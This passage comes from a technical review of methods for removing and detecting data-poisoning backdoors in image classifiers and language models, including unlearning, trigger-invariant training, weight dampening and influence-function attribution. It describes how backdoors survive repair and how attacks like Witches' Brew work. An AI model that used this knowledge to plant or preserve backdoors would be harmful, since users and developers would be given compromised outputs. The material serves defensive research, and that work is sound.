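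The "Disney" attack is the only one of the four with a trigger. The researchers flipped the labels of all 355 training reviews that contained the word, then tried six of the algorithms with one further pass over the data. None of them removed the backdoor. The test is narrow because only 58 test reviews mention Disney, so each one counts for nearly two percentage points. The result is still bad, given that the model was small, the trigger was one word and the forget set was complete.

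The Gaussian poisons test for influence that has no visible effect on behaviour. For each poisoned example $z$, the researchers keep a record of the noise $\xi_z$ they added, whose standard deviation is $\varepsilon$. They then take the original, clean version of the example and compute $g_z$, the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input. The test statistic is

$$I_z=\frac{\langle g_z,\xi_z\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g_z\rVert}.$$

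If the model has no trace of the noise, $g_z$ and $\xi_z$ are independent and $I_z$ follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0. In one run with 750 poisoned pictures, the magnitude of the mean was about 0.35 before unlearning and 0.23 after noisy gradient descent, so about two thirds of the trace remained. For noise the model had never seen, it was 0.01. A value of 0.23 is small for a single picture, but as a mean over 750 pictures it is more than six standard errors from zero.

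Most of these algorithms would have passed a common test, which checks whether the model's loss on a forgotten example is suspiciously low. The Gaussian test is stricter, and it measures dataset-defined unlearning, the only kind that Yoon and colleagues want to call "unlearning". A defender who only cares about a backdoor could tolerate some of this leftover noise, because it doesn't change the model's answers.

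Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. First, removing poisons requires a larger change to the weights than removing the same number of random clean examples, so an algorithm limited to a few steps stops too early. Second, the change that poisons make to the weights is nearly at right angles to the gradients from clean examples, so training on clean data hardly reverses it. They checked both explanations in linear and logistic regression, where each training set has a single best solution and the distances are easy to measure. It is less certain whether the same geometry holds in a deep network.

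The second explanation fits what happens when developers fine-tune a sleeper agent on ordinary answers. But it cannot be the full explanation, because gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening all use the poisoned examples and also failed.

### Gradient ascent and trigger shifting

Gradient ascent does better in some other settings. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that simple ascent on real triggered examples worked well on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, even against an attack designed to resist removal. But it was hard to know when to stop. The first steps moved the weights in a direction that suppressed the backdoor, while further steps moved them in arbitrary directions and damaged ordinary accuracy. The paper's own method was steadier because it restricts the direction of the change using task vectors (the differences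 between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning).

*Ascent Fails to Forget* gives a more general reason for the collateral damage. The forget set and the retain set are statistically related, so a method cannot raise the loss on one without affecting the other. If the forget set is random, making the model worse on it necessarily makes the model worse on the test set too. Poisoned pictures share a trigger, so they are not a random sample, but they are otherwise ordinary pictures. Ascent can lower the model's confidence in the attacker's label by damaging features that the model also uses for clean pictures.

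Even when ascent stops the original attack, the trigger may acquire a new target. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) named this trigger shifting in *Don't Shift the Trigger*. They show that with two classes, ascent pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary training towards the other class, though with different strength.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's class on a triggered input. Ordinary training towards the other class lowers the attacker's score in proportion to $p$, so its updates shrink as the backdoor weakens. Gradient ascent lowers the score in proportion to $1-p$, so its updates are tiny while the backdoor is intact ($p=0.99$) and close to their maximum once it has gone ($p=0.01$). Ascent therefore builds the new association most strongly after the backdoor has stopped firing.

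Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy, Robust Gradient Ascent, which has three terms. The first is gradient ascent on the poisoned examples, with a dynamic penalty that weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds. The second is the usual loss on retained data, and the third keeps the weights close to those of a clean base model. To detect shifting, they insert the trigger into test texts from every class and compare the model's accuracy on these texts with that of a model retrained without the poisoned examples.

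Chapagain and colleagues replace ascent altogether. Their method, Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning or TICU, takes a clean text $x$, makes a copy $\tau(x)$ with the trigger inserted, and trains the model to treat the two alike. If $p$ and $q$ are now the full sets of class probabilities for $x$ and $\tau(x)$, and $h$ is the model's internal representation, the loss is

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda_1\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]+\lambda_2\big[1-\cos\big(h(x),h(\tau(x))\big)\big]+\lambda_3\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2 .$$

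KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal, and $\theta_0$ denotes the weights of the poisoned model. This loss has a minimum at $p=q$, and it doesn't favour moving the lost probability to any particular class. By Pinsker's inequality, if $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le\epsilon$, inserting the trigger can change the probability of any class by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a change of at most 0.1. The bound applies only to texts and triggers for which the divergence is at most $\epsilon$.

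Chapagain and colleagues compared TICU with the best earlier method, usually Robust Gradient Ascent, in 45 combinations of model, task and trigger. The table gives the percentage accuracy on triggered texts for six of them. The "fixed phrase" attack adds the same words to each text, and the "rewritten" attack uses an unusual sentence structure as its trigger.

| Model and task | Trigger | Robust Gradient Ascent | TICU | Retrained without poisons |
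|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | fixed phrase | 84.9 | 90.4 | 89.4 |
| BERT, film reviews | rewritten | 73.8 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
| Llama 2, news topics | fixed phrase | 86.9 | 91.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2, film reviews | fixed phrase | 91.4 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2, news topics | rewritten | 78.1 | 75.6 | 80.9 |
| Mistral, news topics | rewritten | 45.9 | 46.8 | 78.5 |

Robust Gradient Ascent usually comes within a few points of retraining, which is much better than the results of Pawelczyk and colleagues would suggest. The task is also easier, because these models are classifiers choosing among two or four labels. Both methods clearly fail in the last row, where the trigger still causes about a third of the texts to be misclassified.

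The other columns need to be compared with the retrained column. BERT classifies only 74.8% of the rewritten film reviews correctly even when trained without poisoned examples, presumably because the rewriting garbles some of them. Without this comparison, a reader who saw that the model repaired with Robust Gradient Ascent classified 28% of negative reviews as positive might conclude that the backdoor was still strong.

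TICU was the better method in 30 of the 45 combinations. The penalty on changes to the weights mattered most. Without it, the share of texts that flipped to the attacker's class rose from 9% to 41% in one case. This penalty keeps the weights close to the backdoored state, but in Min and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, the lasting repair was the one that moved the weights furthest from that state. Chapagain and colleagues measured accuracy straight after the repair and did not retrain the repaired models, so their method may only be suppressing the backdoor.

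TICU also needs the trigger, which Chapagain and colleagues inferred from the training texts. They ran a detector that groups the texts by their internal representations and flags small, tight clusters, then took as the trigger whatever words or sentence structure the flagged texts had in common. They did not measure how many of the flagged texts were poisoned. The published figures therefore reflect the detector and the repair together, and a poor result could come from either.

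An approximate trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tested repairs that used substitute triggers, which are patterns that the attacker never used but that a search found also activate the backdoor. The researchers added these patterns to images and fine-tuned the model on them with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate afterwards stayed above 95% for three of the backdoors. It fell to near chance for a fourth, but that kind of backdoor survived on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The paper attributes these failures to many different inputs activating the same backdoor, so training against one leaves the others working.

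### When the list is incomplete

A developer who checks a random sample of a huge dataset will find some of the poisons and miss the rest. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, made this a problem of its own. Let $P$ be the set of all poisoned examples and $F\subseteq P$ the ones that the defender has identified. The identified fraction is

$$\alpha=\frac{|F|}{|P|}.$$

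The defender knows $|F|$ but not $|P|$, so does not know $\alpha$. A good method should restore correct answers on triggered inputs when $\alpha$ is low, and should keep the model's accuracy on all other inputs.

In privacy cases, retraining on $R=D\setminus F$ is the gold standard because $F$ contains everything that must be removed. When $\alpha<1$, the retain set $R$ still contains the missed poisons $P\setminus F$, and training on it teaches the model the backdoor again. A method that imitates retraining perfectly would therefore fail in the same way. Methods that protect the model's behaviour on $R$ also protect the backdoor, because it is part of that behaviour. More computing power does not help, because the defender still does not know which examples in $R$ are poisoned.

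Goel and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with two kinds of manipulation. The first was the simple backdoor from *BadNets*, with a small white patch as the trigger. For the second, interclass confusion, they swapped the labels of half the pictures in each of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, without adding a trigger. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 and tried five methods, including full retraining.

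When 1% of the training images carried the trigger, retraining did not help until the defender had found more than about 80% of those images. SCRUB and ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set also did poorly. Against the swapped labels, retraining worked steadily better as the defender found more of them.

Finding 80% of the poisons helps little because retraining on the remaining data is close to training a new model on a dataset poisoned at 0.2%. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so 1% is 500 poisons. A defender who finds 80% of them deletes 400 and retrains on 49,600 pictures, of which 100, or about 0.2%, still carry the trigger. Goel and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that started with 100 poisons among 50,000 pictures, which is almost the same training set.

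Such a model has a backdoor only if 100 poisons are enough to create one. Goel and colleagues write that the 0.2% runs gave consistent results, although the caption to their results mentions only the 1% and 2% runs when it describes the failure at 80%. Retraining may do better in the 0.2% runs, where finding 80% of the 100 poisons leaves only 20. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) provide firmer evidence in *Potion*, where they repeated the experiments with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisons on two datasets. Before any repair, their models classified triggered pictures correctly only 18% as often as clean models did, averaged over the settings. A third of those settings used 100 poisons, so if 100 had been too few to plant the backdoor, those settings alone would have pushed the average above 33%.

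Suppose that a backdoor fails to form when fewer than $k$ poisons remain. Retraining then works only if $(1-\alpha)|P|<k$, or

$$\alpha>1-\frac{k}{|P|}.$$

With $k=100$, the defender has to find more than 80% of 500 poisons, 90% of 1,000 or 98% of 5,000, so an attacker can make the clean-up harder by adding more poisons. This assumes that the number of poisons matters rather than their share of the data, which is a simplification, but Souly and colleagues found roughly this pattern in language models.

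Goel and colleagues caution that defenders may be unable to use the identified poisons to find the missing ones before retraining if the identified set is small and the manipulation is subtle. This is because each of their pictures has 3,072 numbers and the defender may have only a few hundred examples to learn from.

### Dampening the weights that poisons use

One method did work with a short list. Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the white-patch backdoor when the defender had identified just 10% of the poisons, which is 50 pictures out of 500. It does no training at all. The steps are:

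1. For each weight $\theta_i$, compute its importance $I_{F,i}$ to the identified poisons. This is roughly the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, and it is large if small changes to the weight would strongly affect the model's answers on those examples.
2. Compute the importance $I_{D,i}$ of the same weight to the training set as a whole.
3. Select every weight for which $I_{F,i}>c\,I_{D,i}$, where $c$ is a threshold that the defender chooses.
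4. Multiply each selected weight by $\min(\lambda I_{D,i}/I_{F,i},\,1)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the dampening. The more a weight specialises in the poisons, the more it shrinks.

The missed poisons do little harm here because they count only as part of an average over the whole training set. If 1% of the set is poisoned, a weight that matters only to poisoned pictures, and equally to all of them, is 100 times as important to the known poisons as to the average training picture. This is true whether the defender has found 50 poisons or 450. If the defender retrains the model instead, it keeps learning the backdoor from each missed poison at every pass over the data.

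The method depends on the backdoor being concentrated in a few weights. Goel and colleagues found a handful of extreme ratios for the white patch, some around 800. For the swapped labels, none reached 200. Confusing cats with dogs seems to involve many weights that the model also needs to tell them apart. Selective Synaptic Dampening gave no improvement on that test at any value of $\alpha$.

This probably also explains why the same algorithm failed for Pawelczyk and colleagues, even though they gave it every poisoned example. Their image attacks had no trigger, and they attributed the difference in results to their attacks being more adversarial. A visible patch that always leads to the same label is about the easiest thing for a network to store in a few weights. An attacker who knew about the method could try to spread the backdoor across more weights, but Goel and colleagues did not test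 attacks designed to resist unlearning.

Even where the method worked, it made the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, averaged over the values of $\alpha$, while the other methods barely reduced it. Results also depended heavily on the threshold and the strength of dampening. The method's speed is an advantage, since one run took under two minutes and retraining took 50.

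SCRUB did well in one further experiment, on medical scans with only two possible labels, where pushing the model away from the wrong label means pushing it towards the right one. The same push produces trigger shifting. It helps with poisoned pictures whose labels the attacker changed, but a picture that already belonged to the attacker's class could now be misclassified when it carries the trigger. The good result should not be expected to carry over to tasks with many labels, and SCRUB's results on CIFAR-10 support this.

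### Choosing a threshold with contaminated data

Schoepf and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of dampening while reducing the damage, which they thought came mostly from errors in the importance estimates. Dampening selects weights by a ratio of these estimates. If the estimate in the denominator is wrongly close to zero, the ratio becomes very large and dampening shrinks a weight that the model needs.

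Their version measures how sensitive the model's output is to each weight, without using labels or the loss:

$$\Omega_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x_k;\theta)\rVert_2}{\partial\theta_i}\right| .$$

Here $f(x_k;\theta)$ is the model's output on example $k$. An earlier variant squared the norm. The derivative of the squared norm is $2\lVert f\rVert$ times the derivative of the norm, so squaring gives extra weight to examples with large outputs and produces more extreme importance values. Dropping the square roughly halved the loss of accuracy.

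The other improvement concerns the threshold $c$. Goel and colleagues had chosen settings by giving equal weight to ordinary accuracy and to the share of identified poisons whose classification changed. Schoepf and colleagues point out two problems with scoring a repair this way when the data are contaminated:

- When the repair works, the missed poisons in the retain set move from the attacker's label to their true one. If the defender measures accuracy on that set, this counts as a loss, because the recorded labels are the attacker's.
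- Some poisons already had the right label. A picture from the attacker's class that carries the trigger should not change its classification, and a method that tries to change every poison has to damage the model to do it.

Their search, called Poison Trigger Neutralisation, starts with a cautious threshold that changes few weights, then loosens it in small steps. After each step it measures, on the identified poisons only, how often the model still predicts their recorded labels. It stops when this rate has fallen to 20% of its starting value. Stopping there, rather than at zero, allows for poisons whose labels were correct and keeps the search from damaging the model more generally. The method assumes that serious damage begins only after the backdoor is gone, which held in their experiments.

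The table gives averages over both datasets and all three numbers of poisons. The first two columns cover cases where the defender has identified between 10% and 100% of the poisons. The next two cover a harder test in which the defender has one poisoned picture. "Healed" is the model's accuracy on triggered pictures, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poisons.

| Method | Healed, 10% to 100% identified | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) | Healed, one poison identified | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) |
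|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potion (both changes) | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% | −1.3 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening with the new search | 87.5% | −3.8 | 18.2% | 0.0 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.4% | −5.7 | 18.2% | 0.0 |
| Retraining on the retain set | 40.7% | 0.0 | 19.5% | +0.1 |
| No repair | 18.2% | 0.0 | 18.2% | 0.0 |

Retraining's 40.7% average overstates how well it works when some poisons haven't been found, because it includes the cases where the defender had found them all. Potion did better on both repair and accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 for retraining.

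When the defender knew only one poisoned example, Potion recovered about 60% of the lost accuracy on triggered pictures, while the original dampening method had no effect. Potion's recovery varied considerably between settings, with a standard deviation of nearly 15 points. Schoepf and colleagues also report success with a larger network, a vision transformer, on the much bigger ImageNet dataset. They kept the method's settings unchanged and used two additional triggers, a faint wave pattern over the whole picture and a patch that moves from corner to corner.

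All these methods for working from a partial list of poisons were tested on image classifiers, whereas a generative language model has no single correct label to return to. Goel and colleagues' experiments also assume that the identified poisons are a random sample of the full set. This is reasonable if a developer inspects a random part of the data by hand, but an automatic detector is more likely to find the conspicuous poisons and miss the subtle ones, and it will also flag some clean examples. If the attacker used two triggers and the detector found only examples with one of them, the importance scores would not show which weights serve the other.

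## Finding the poisoned training examples and deleting them

Corrective unlearning starts from at least one known poisoned example. A defender who has the training data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned can search it for examples on which a trained model behaves unusually, or wait until the model misbehaves and trace the misbehaviour back to the examples responsible. Either approach produces a list of suspected examples to pass to an unlearning algorithm.

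### Screening the data without a misfire

Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to pictures of cars and labels them as cats. The network learns to answer "cat" for both real cats and marked cars, but it relies on cat features for the cats and on car features plus the mark for the cars. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues used this difference in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They train a network on the suspect data, record the activity of its last hidden layer for every example, and split each class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. If the groups are clearly distinct, the smaller one probably contains the poisons. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes two weaknesses. K-means always returns two groups, even when the class is clean, and it may not separate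 the poisons from the rest when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of assigning it to a group. Let $R(x_i)$ be the network's internal representation of example $x_i$, $\bar R$ the average over all examples with the same label, and $v$ the direction in which these representations vary most. The score is

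$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

When a group of poisons has representations far from the others, it increases the variance in its direction, so $v$ tends to point towards it and the poisons get high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that if poisons make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class, and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the score separates the groups reliably when the squared distance between their means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. This distance is about $11\sigma$ at $\varepsilon=5\%$ and about $24\sigma$ at 1%, so rarer poisons have to be farther from the clean examples for the guarantee to hold.

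On CIFAR-10, 250 poisons were enough to make a network misclassify more than 90% of triggered test pictures. After Tran and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring examples and retrained, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the algorithm deletes $1.5m$ examples from every class, where $m$ is an upper bound on the number of poisons. With $m=250$ and ten classes, it deletes 3,750 pictures, at least 3,500 of them clean. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same score to models that work with source code.

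Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, looked at how quickly a network learns each example. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. The average loss on the poisoned images always fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, because a trigger that always predicts the same label is easier to learn than what a cat looks like. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was close to zero after two passes over the data.

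Deleting the examples with the lowest loss is still not enough. Some poisons have a high loss even when the average is low, and some attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisons left. After about 20 passes, many clean pictures have a low loss too. Li, Koren and colleagues therefore changed the training itself. For the first 20 of 100 passes, the loss for each example is

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell,\qquad \gamma=0.5,$$

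where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss. Whenever an example's loss drops below 0.5, training pushes it back up. This keeps clean examples from settling at a low loss, while the poisons, which the network learns much faster, still slip below the threshold. The method then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining passes, it uses gradient ascent on the isolated examples and ordinary training on the others.

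Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, with a worst case of 29.8%. Accuracy on clean pictures averaged 84.8%, slightly better than without the defence but below the 89.1% from training on clean data. The method had isolated at most 500 of the 5,000 poisons, so at least 4,500 were still in the training data with the attacker's labels. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, retraining with far fewer missed poisons brought the backdoor back. Gradient ascent on a few poisons apparently counteracts what the model learns from the rest, because all the poisons share one link between trigger and label.

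Isolating a fixed 1% suits a heavily poisoned dataset. If only 125 of 50,000 examples were poisoned, the isolated 500 would include at least 375 clean ones, and gradient ascent would damage the model's performance on those. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* also requires the defender to control the training run from the start. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) found that Anti-Backdoor Learning's clean accuracy dropped sharply as the attack success rate fell, and attributed the drop to excessive unlearning. Its method stops unlearning a poisoned example once the model no longer gives it the attacker's label.

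*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines detection and unlearning for language models. It assumes the defender has only the trained model and a small set of clean texts, not the training data, so it screens the inputs that arrive in use. Each input gets two scores. The first measures how far the input's internal representation lies from those of the clean texts, using the three layers that best separate the classes. The second adapts the spectral idea to a single input by measuring how strongly one direction dominates the changes in its representation from each layer to the next. The method flags inputs whose combined score exceeds a threshold that about 5% of clean texts would also exceed.

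To unlearn the backdoor, Hu, Ding and colleagues train a LoRA on a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on flagged inputs and stay accurate on clean ones. They tested classifiers built on BERT, BART and two models with 3 billion parameters. The detector missed 6.3% of triggered inputs on average and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. On film reviews, unlearning reduced the attack success rate to between 0% and 5.8% for every model and attack. But these reviews have only two possible labels, so the unlearning may have caused trigger shifting, which the published measures would not detect.

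### Why most flagged examples are clean

A detector can have low error rates and still produce a list that is mostly wrong. Let $\pi$ be the share of poisons in the data, $d$ the share of poisons that the detector finds, and $f$ the share of clean examples that it flags by mistake. The precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisons, is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

If 125 of 50,000 training examples are poisoned, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate finds about 112 of them and also flags about 499 of the 49,875 clean examples. About 18% of the flagged examples are then poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.23%.

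The problem is worse for a detector that screens live inputs. If one request in a thousand contained the trigger, a detector with the average error rates of *DUP* would flag about 63 clean requests for every triggered one it caught. Unlearning would then train the model to change its answers mostly on clean requests, unless someone checked the flagged requests first.

The harm done by clean examples on the list depends on how the defender uses it. Deleting 499 clean pictures out of 50,000 before retraining does almost no harm, while gradient ascent on the same pictures pushes the model away from 499 correct answers. A defender who has seen the backdoor cause a wrong output can try to shorten the list by looking only for the training examples that caused that output.

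### The influence function

The direct way to answer this is to delete one training example, retrain the model and see how the output changes, then repeat the process for every other example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a cheaper approximation from statistics into machine learning. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss over $n$ training examples and $\hat\theta$ the weights that minimise it. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

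$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\big[L(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0 .$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, the new weights are close to the old ones. Since $\nabla L(\hat\theta)=0$, the first term is approximately $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. Solving for the change in the weights gives

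$$\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average loss, so deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$. By the chain rule, the deletion changes the loss on a test input $z_{\text{te}}$ by about $S/n$, where

$$S(z,z_{\text{te}})=\nabla\ell(z_{\text{te}};\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

If the test input carries the label that the model predicted, a high score means that the training example supported the prediction.

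The numbers are easy to follow in a toy model that has one weight per feature and predicts the weight of whichever feature the input contains. Suppose that 10 of 100 training examples contain a trigger, five with the label 1 and five with the label 0, and that the loss is half the squared error. The best trigger weight is then the average label, 0.5. For a test input with the trigger and the label 1, the gradient is $0.5-1=-0.5$, and it is the same for a training example of that kind. The Hessian entry for this weight is $10/100=0.1$, because a tenth of the examples use it. The score is

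$$S=\frac{(-0.5)(-0.5)}{0.1}=2.5,$$

which predicts that deleting the training example will raise the test loss by 0.025. Actually retraining on the other 99 examples changes the weight to 4/9 and raises the loss from 0.125 to 0.154, an increase of 0.029.

If 50 examples contained the trigger, again split evenly between the two labels, the Hessian entry would be 0.5 and the score only 0.5. The inverse Hessian therefore accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain a weight. A plain product of gradients would give the same score in both cases.

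The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, which is not guaranteed for deep networks. The Hessian is also too large to compute directly. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approximation, EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it replaces the large matrix with a product of two small ones, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. In this example, each small matrix has a million entries, and inverting the two separately is enough to invert their product. The eigenvalue correction then adjusts the size of the curvature in each direction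 to fit the data better. Researchers have used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

TRAK, another widely used attribution method, compresses each gradient by random projection and treats the model as linear in the compressed gradients. Both methods are meant to find the training examples behind an output, but neither was precise enough to find the poisoned examples in the experiments below.

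### Δ-Influence

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, look at how influence scores change when the defender alters the test input. Their method needs the trained model, the training data and one misclassified test input that the attack has affected. It works as follows:

1. Pair the test input with the label that the model wrongly predicted, and use EK-FAC to compute its influence score with every training example.
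2. Make several altered copies of the test input. Each gets a random label and a random image change, such as a rotation, a blur or a shift in colour.
3. For every training example, compute the score again with each copy and subtract the original score.
4. Flag the training example if the change is below a negative threshold for all the copies, or for all but a small permitted number, usually one.
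5. Pass the flagged examples to an unlearning algorithm.

In the toy model, changing the test label from 1 to 0 changes the test gradient from −0.5 to 0.5. The score of a trigger example with the label 1 drops from 2.5 to −2.5, while the score of an example without the trigger stays at zero. Li, Li and colleagues call this drop influence collapse. (Their printed formula has a minus sign that would turn the drop into a rise, but their results follow the convention used here.) In a real network, the scores of some clean examples also drop, so the method takes a vote over several copies. A poisoned example's score should drop for every copy, while most clean examples should have at least one copy for which their score doesn't drop.

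The researchers tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three attacks. The first used a patch in the corner of the picture as its trigger, and the second used a faint pattern over the whole picture. The third, Witches' Brew, has no trigger. It makes almost invisible changes to training pictures, leaves their labels correct, and causes the model to misclassify a chosen test picture. Each attack used 500 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10 and 125 in CIFAR-100, except the patch attack, which needed 350 in CIFAR-100 to work. Each cell below gives the percentage of poisons found, then the precision.

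| Method | CIFAR-10, faint pattern | CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-100, faint pattern | CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | CIFAR-100, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ-Influence | 100 / 13.3 | 19.4 / 3.3 | 99.1 / 17.6 | 100 / 2.9 | 62.4 / 2.1 | 96.9 / 37.3 |
| EK-FAC | 100 / 2.9 | 17.4 / 0.8 | 67.1 / 2.8 | 96.8 / 0.9 | 47.2 / 0.4 | 70.0 / 3.2 |
| TRAK | 70.6 / 1.4 | 49.8 / 1.0 | 93.6 / 1.9 | 96.8 / 0.5 | 48.0 / 0.2 | 100 / 1.4 |
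| Activation clustering | 99.1 / 2.2 | 93.4 / 2.1 | 94.9 / 2.2 | 100 / 0.6 | 55.2 / 0.3 | 96.3 / 1.6 |
| Spectral signatures | 88.3 / 1.3 | 96.8 / 1.4 | 88.3 / 3.6 | 78.4 / 0.5 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 82.6 / 1.3 |
| Frequency analysis | 3.2 / 0.4 | 93.6 / 10.2 | 72.3 / 8.0 | 2.4 / 0.1 | 78.4 / 1.8 | 85.7 / 5.3 |

The attack success rate was below 5% in all six cases after retraining without the examples that Δ-Influence flagged. Activation clustering and EK-FAC, the next best methods, achieved this in three.

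Because precision was low, the lists of flagged pictures were very long. For the faint pattern in CIFAR-100, Δ-Influence must have flagged about 4,300 pictures to find the 125 poisons. EK-FAC flagged about 13,000 and TRAK about 24,000, almost half the training set. Even the best method's false-alarm rate was around 8%, well above the 1% in the earlier example. Even so, on the two Witches' Brew tests, Δ-Influence's retrained models were only about one percentage point less accurate than models retrained after deleting just the true poisons.

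Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the Witches' Brew poisons in CIFAR-10 but still stopped the attack completely. To check this, Li, Li and colleagues deleted the other 80.6% instead, and the attack succeeded every time. The attack depended on a small minority of the poisons, so the percentage found can be a poor guide to whether an attack will still work. For the faint pattern, nearly all the poisons had to be deleted to stop the attack.

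The method needed both kinds of alteration to the test input. With random labels alone, it found nearly all the patch poisons in CIFAR-100, but precision fell from 37.3% to 3.1%. With image changes alone, it found only half of them. A misclassified test picture can be a more useful starting point for a defender than a known poisoned training picture. Against Witches' Brew, starting from the poisoned picture stopped the attack on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10.

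Δ-Influence produces a shorter, more precise list of suspect training examples when it has more misclassified pictures to work from. On Imagenette, a small set of larger pictures, its precision against the patch attack was 49.0% with one misclassified picture and 67.2% with ten. EK-FAC also stopped this attack, leaving a success rate of 0.3%, compared with 0.8% for Δ-Influence. But EK-FAC deleted more clean examples, which reduced test accuracy to 68.7%, compared with 79.7% for Δ-Influence.

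These comparisons may overstate how well the detectors would work in a real investigation. The researchers tuned each detector on a small validation set for the best balance between detection and false alarms, which seems to require knowing some of the poisoned examples. A defender who has only one strange output to work from would not have such a validation set.

### Which unlearning algorithms tolerate a bad list

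Li, Li and colleagues also tested five unlearning algorithms on their flagged examples. Full retraining worked well, as did continuing to train the existing model on the unflagged data, which takes much less compute. SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the attacks but greatly reduced the model's accuracy because so many flagged examples were clean. The fifth method, which trains the model to imitate an incompetent network on the flagged data, did not remove the attacks reliably.

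Running SCRUB on the longer lists from EK-FAC, activation clustering or spectral signatures produced models that were no better than randomly initialised ones.

This is almost the reverse of Goel and colleagues' results with short lists, where Selective Synaptic Dampening worked and retraining failed. Retraining still works when the list wrongly includes clean examples, and dampening still works when it misses poisoned ones. A real detector usually makes both kinds of mistake, and the defender cannot measure either.

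If enough of the poisoned examples have been found, retraining from scratch without them is guaranteed to remove the backdoor. Continued training starts from the poisoned weights, so it may only suppress the backdoor.

### Influence without the low-loss penalty

More fundamentally, influence scores can miss poisons because they estimate the effect of deleting one example at a time. If all ten trigger examples in the toy model had the label 1, the trigger weight would be exactly 1, and each example's loss and gradient would be zero. Each example would then get an influence score of zero, which is correct for a single deletion because the other nine would keep the weight at 1. But the ten examples together are the only reason the model outputs 1, so the scores are useless for finding the group.

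Standard influence methods tend to give low scores to training examples with low loss, which Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call the low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 pictures, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. The networks then classified every handwritten zero in the test set as an aeroplane, so the added zeros were clearly responsible. But none of the standard influence methods consistently ranked those zeros at the top, and influence functions gave the highest scores to frogs. The networks had learned the zeros so well that the typical loss on a zero was several orders of magnitude lower than on the other pictures.

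The remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. The best version does this at several checkpoints saved during training and adds up the results:

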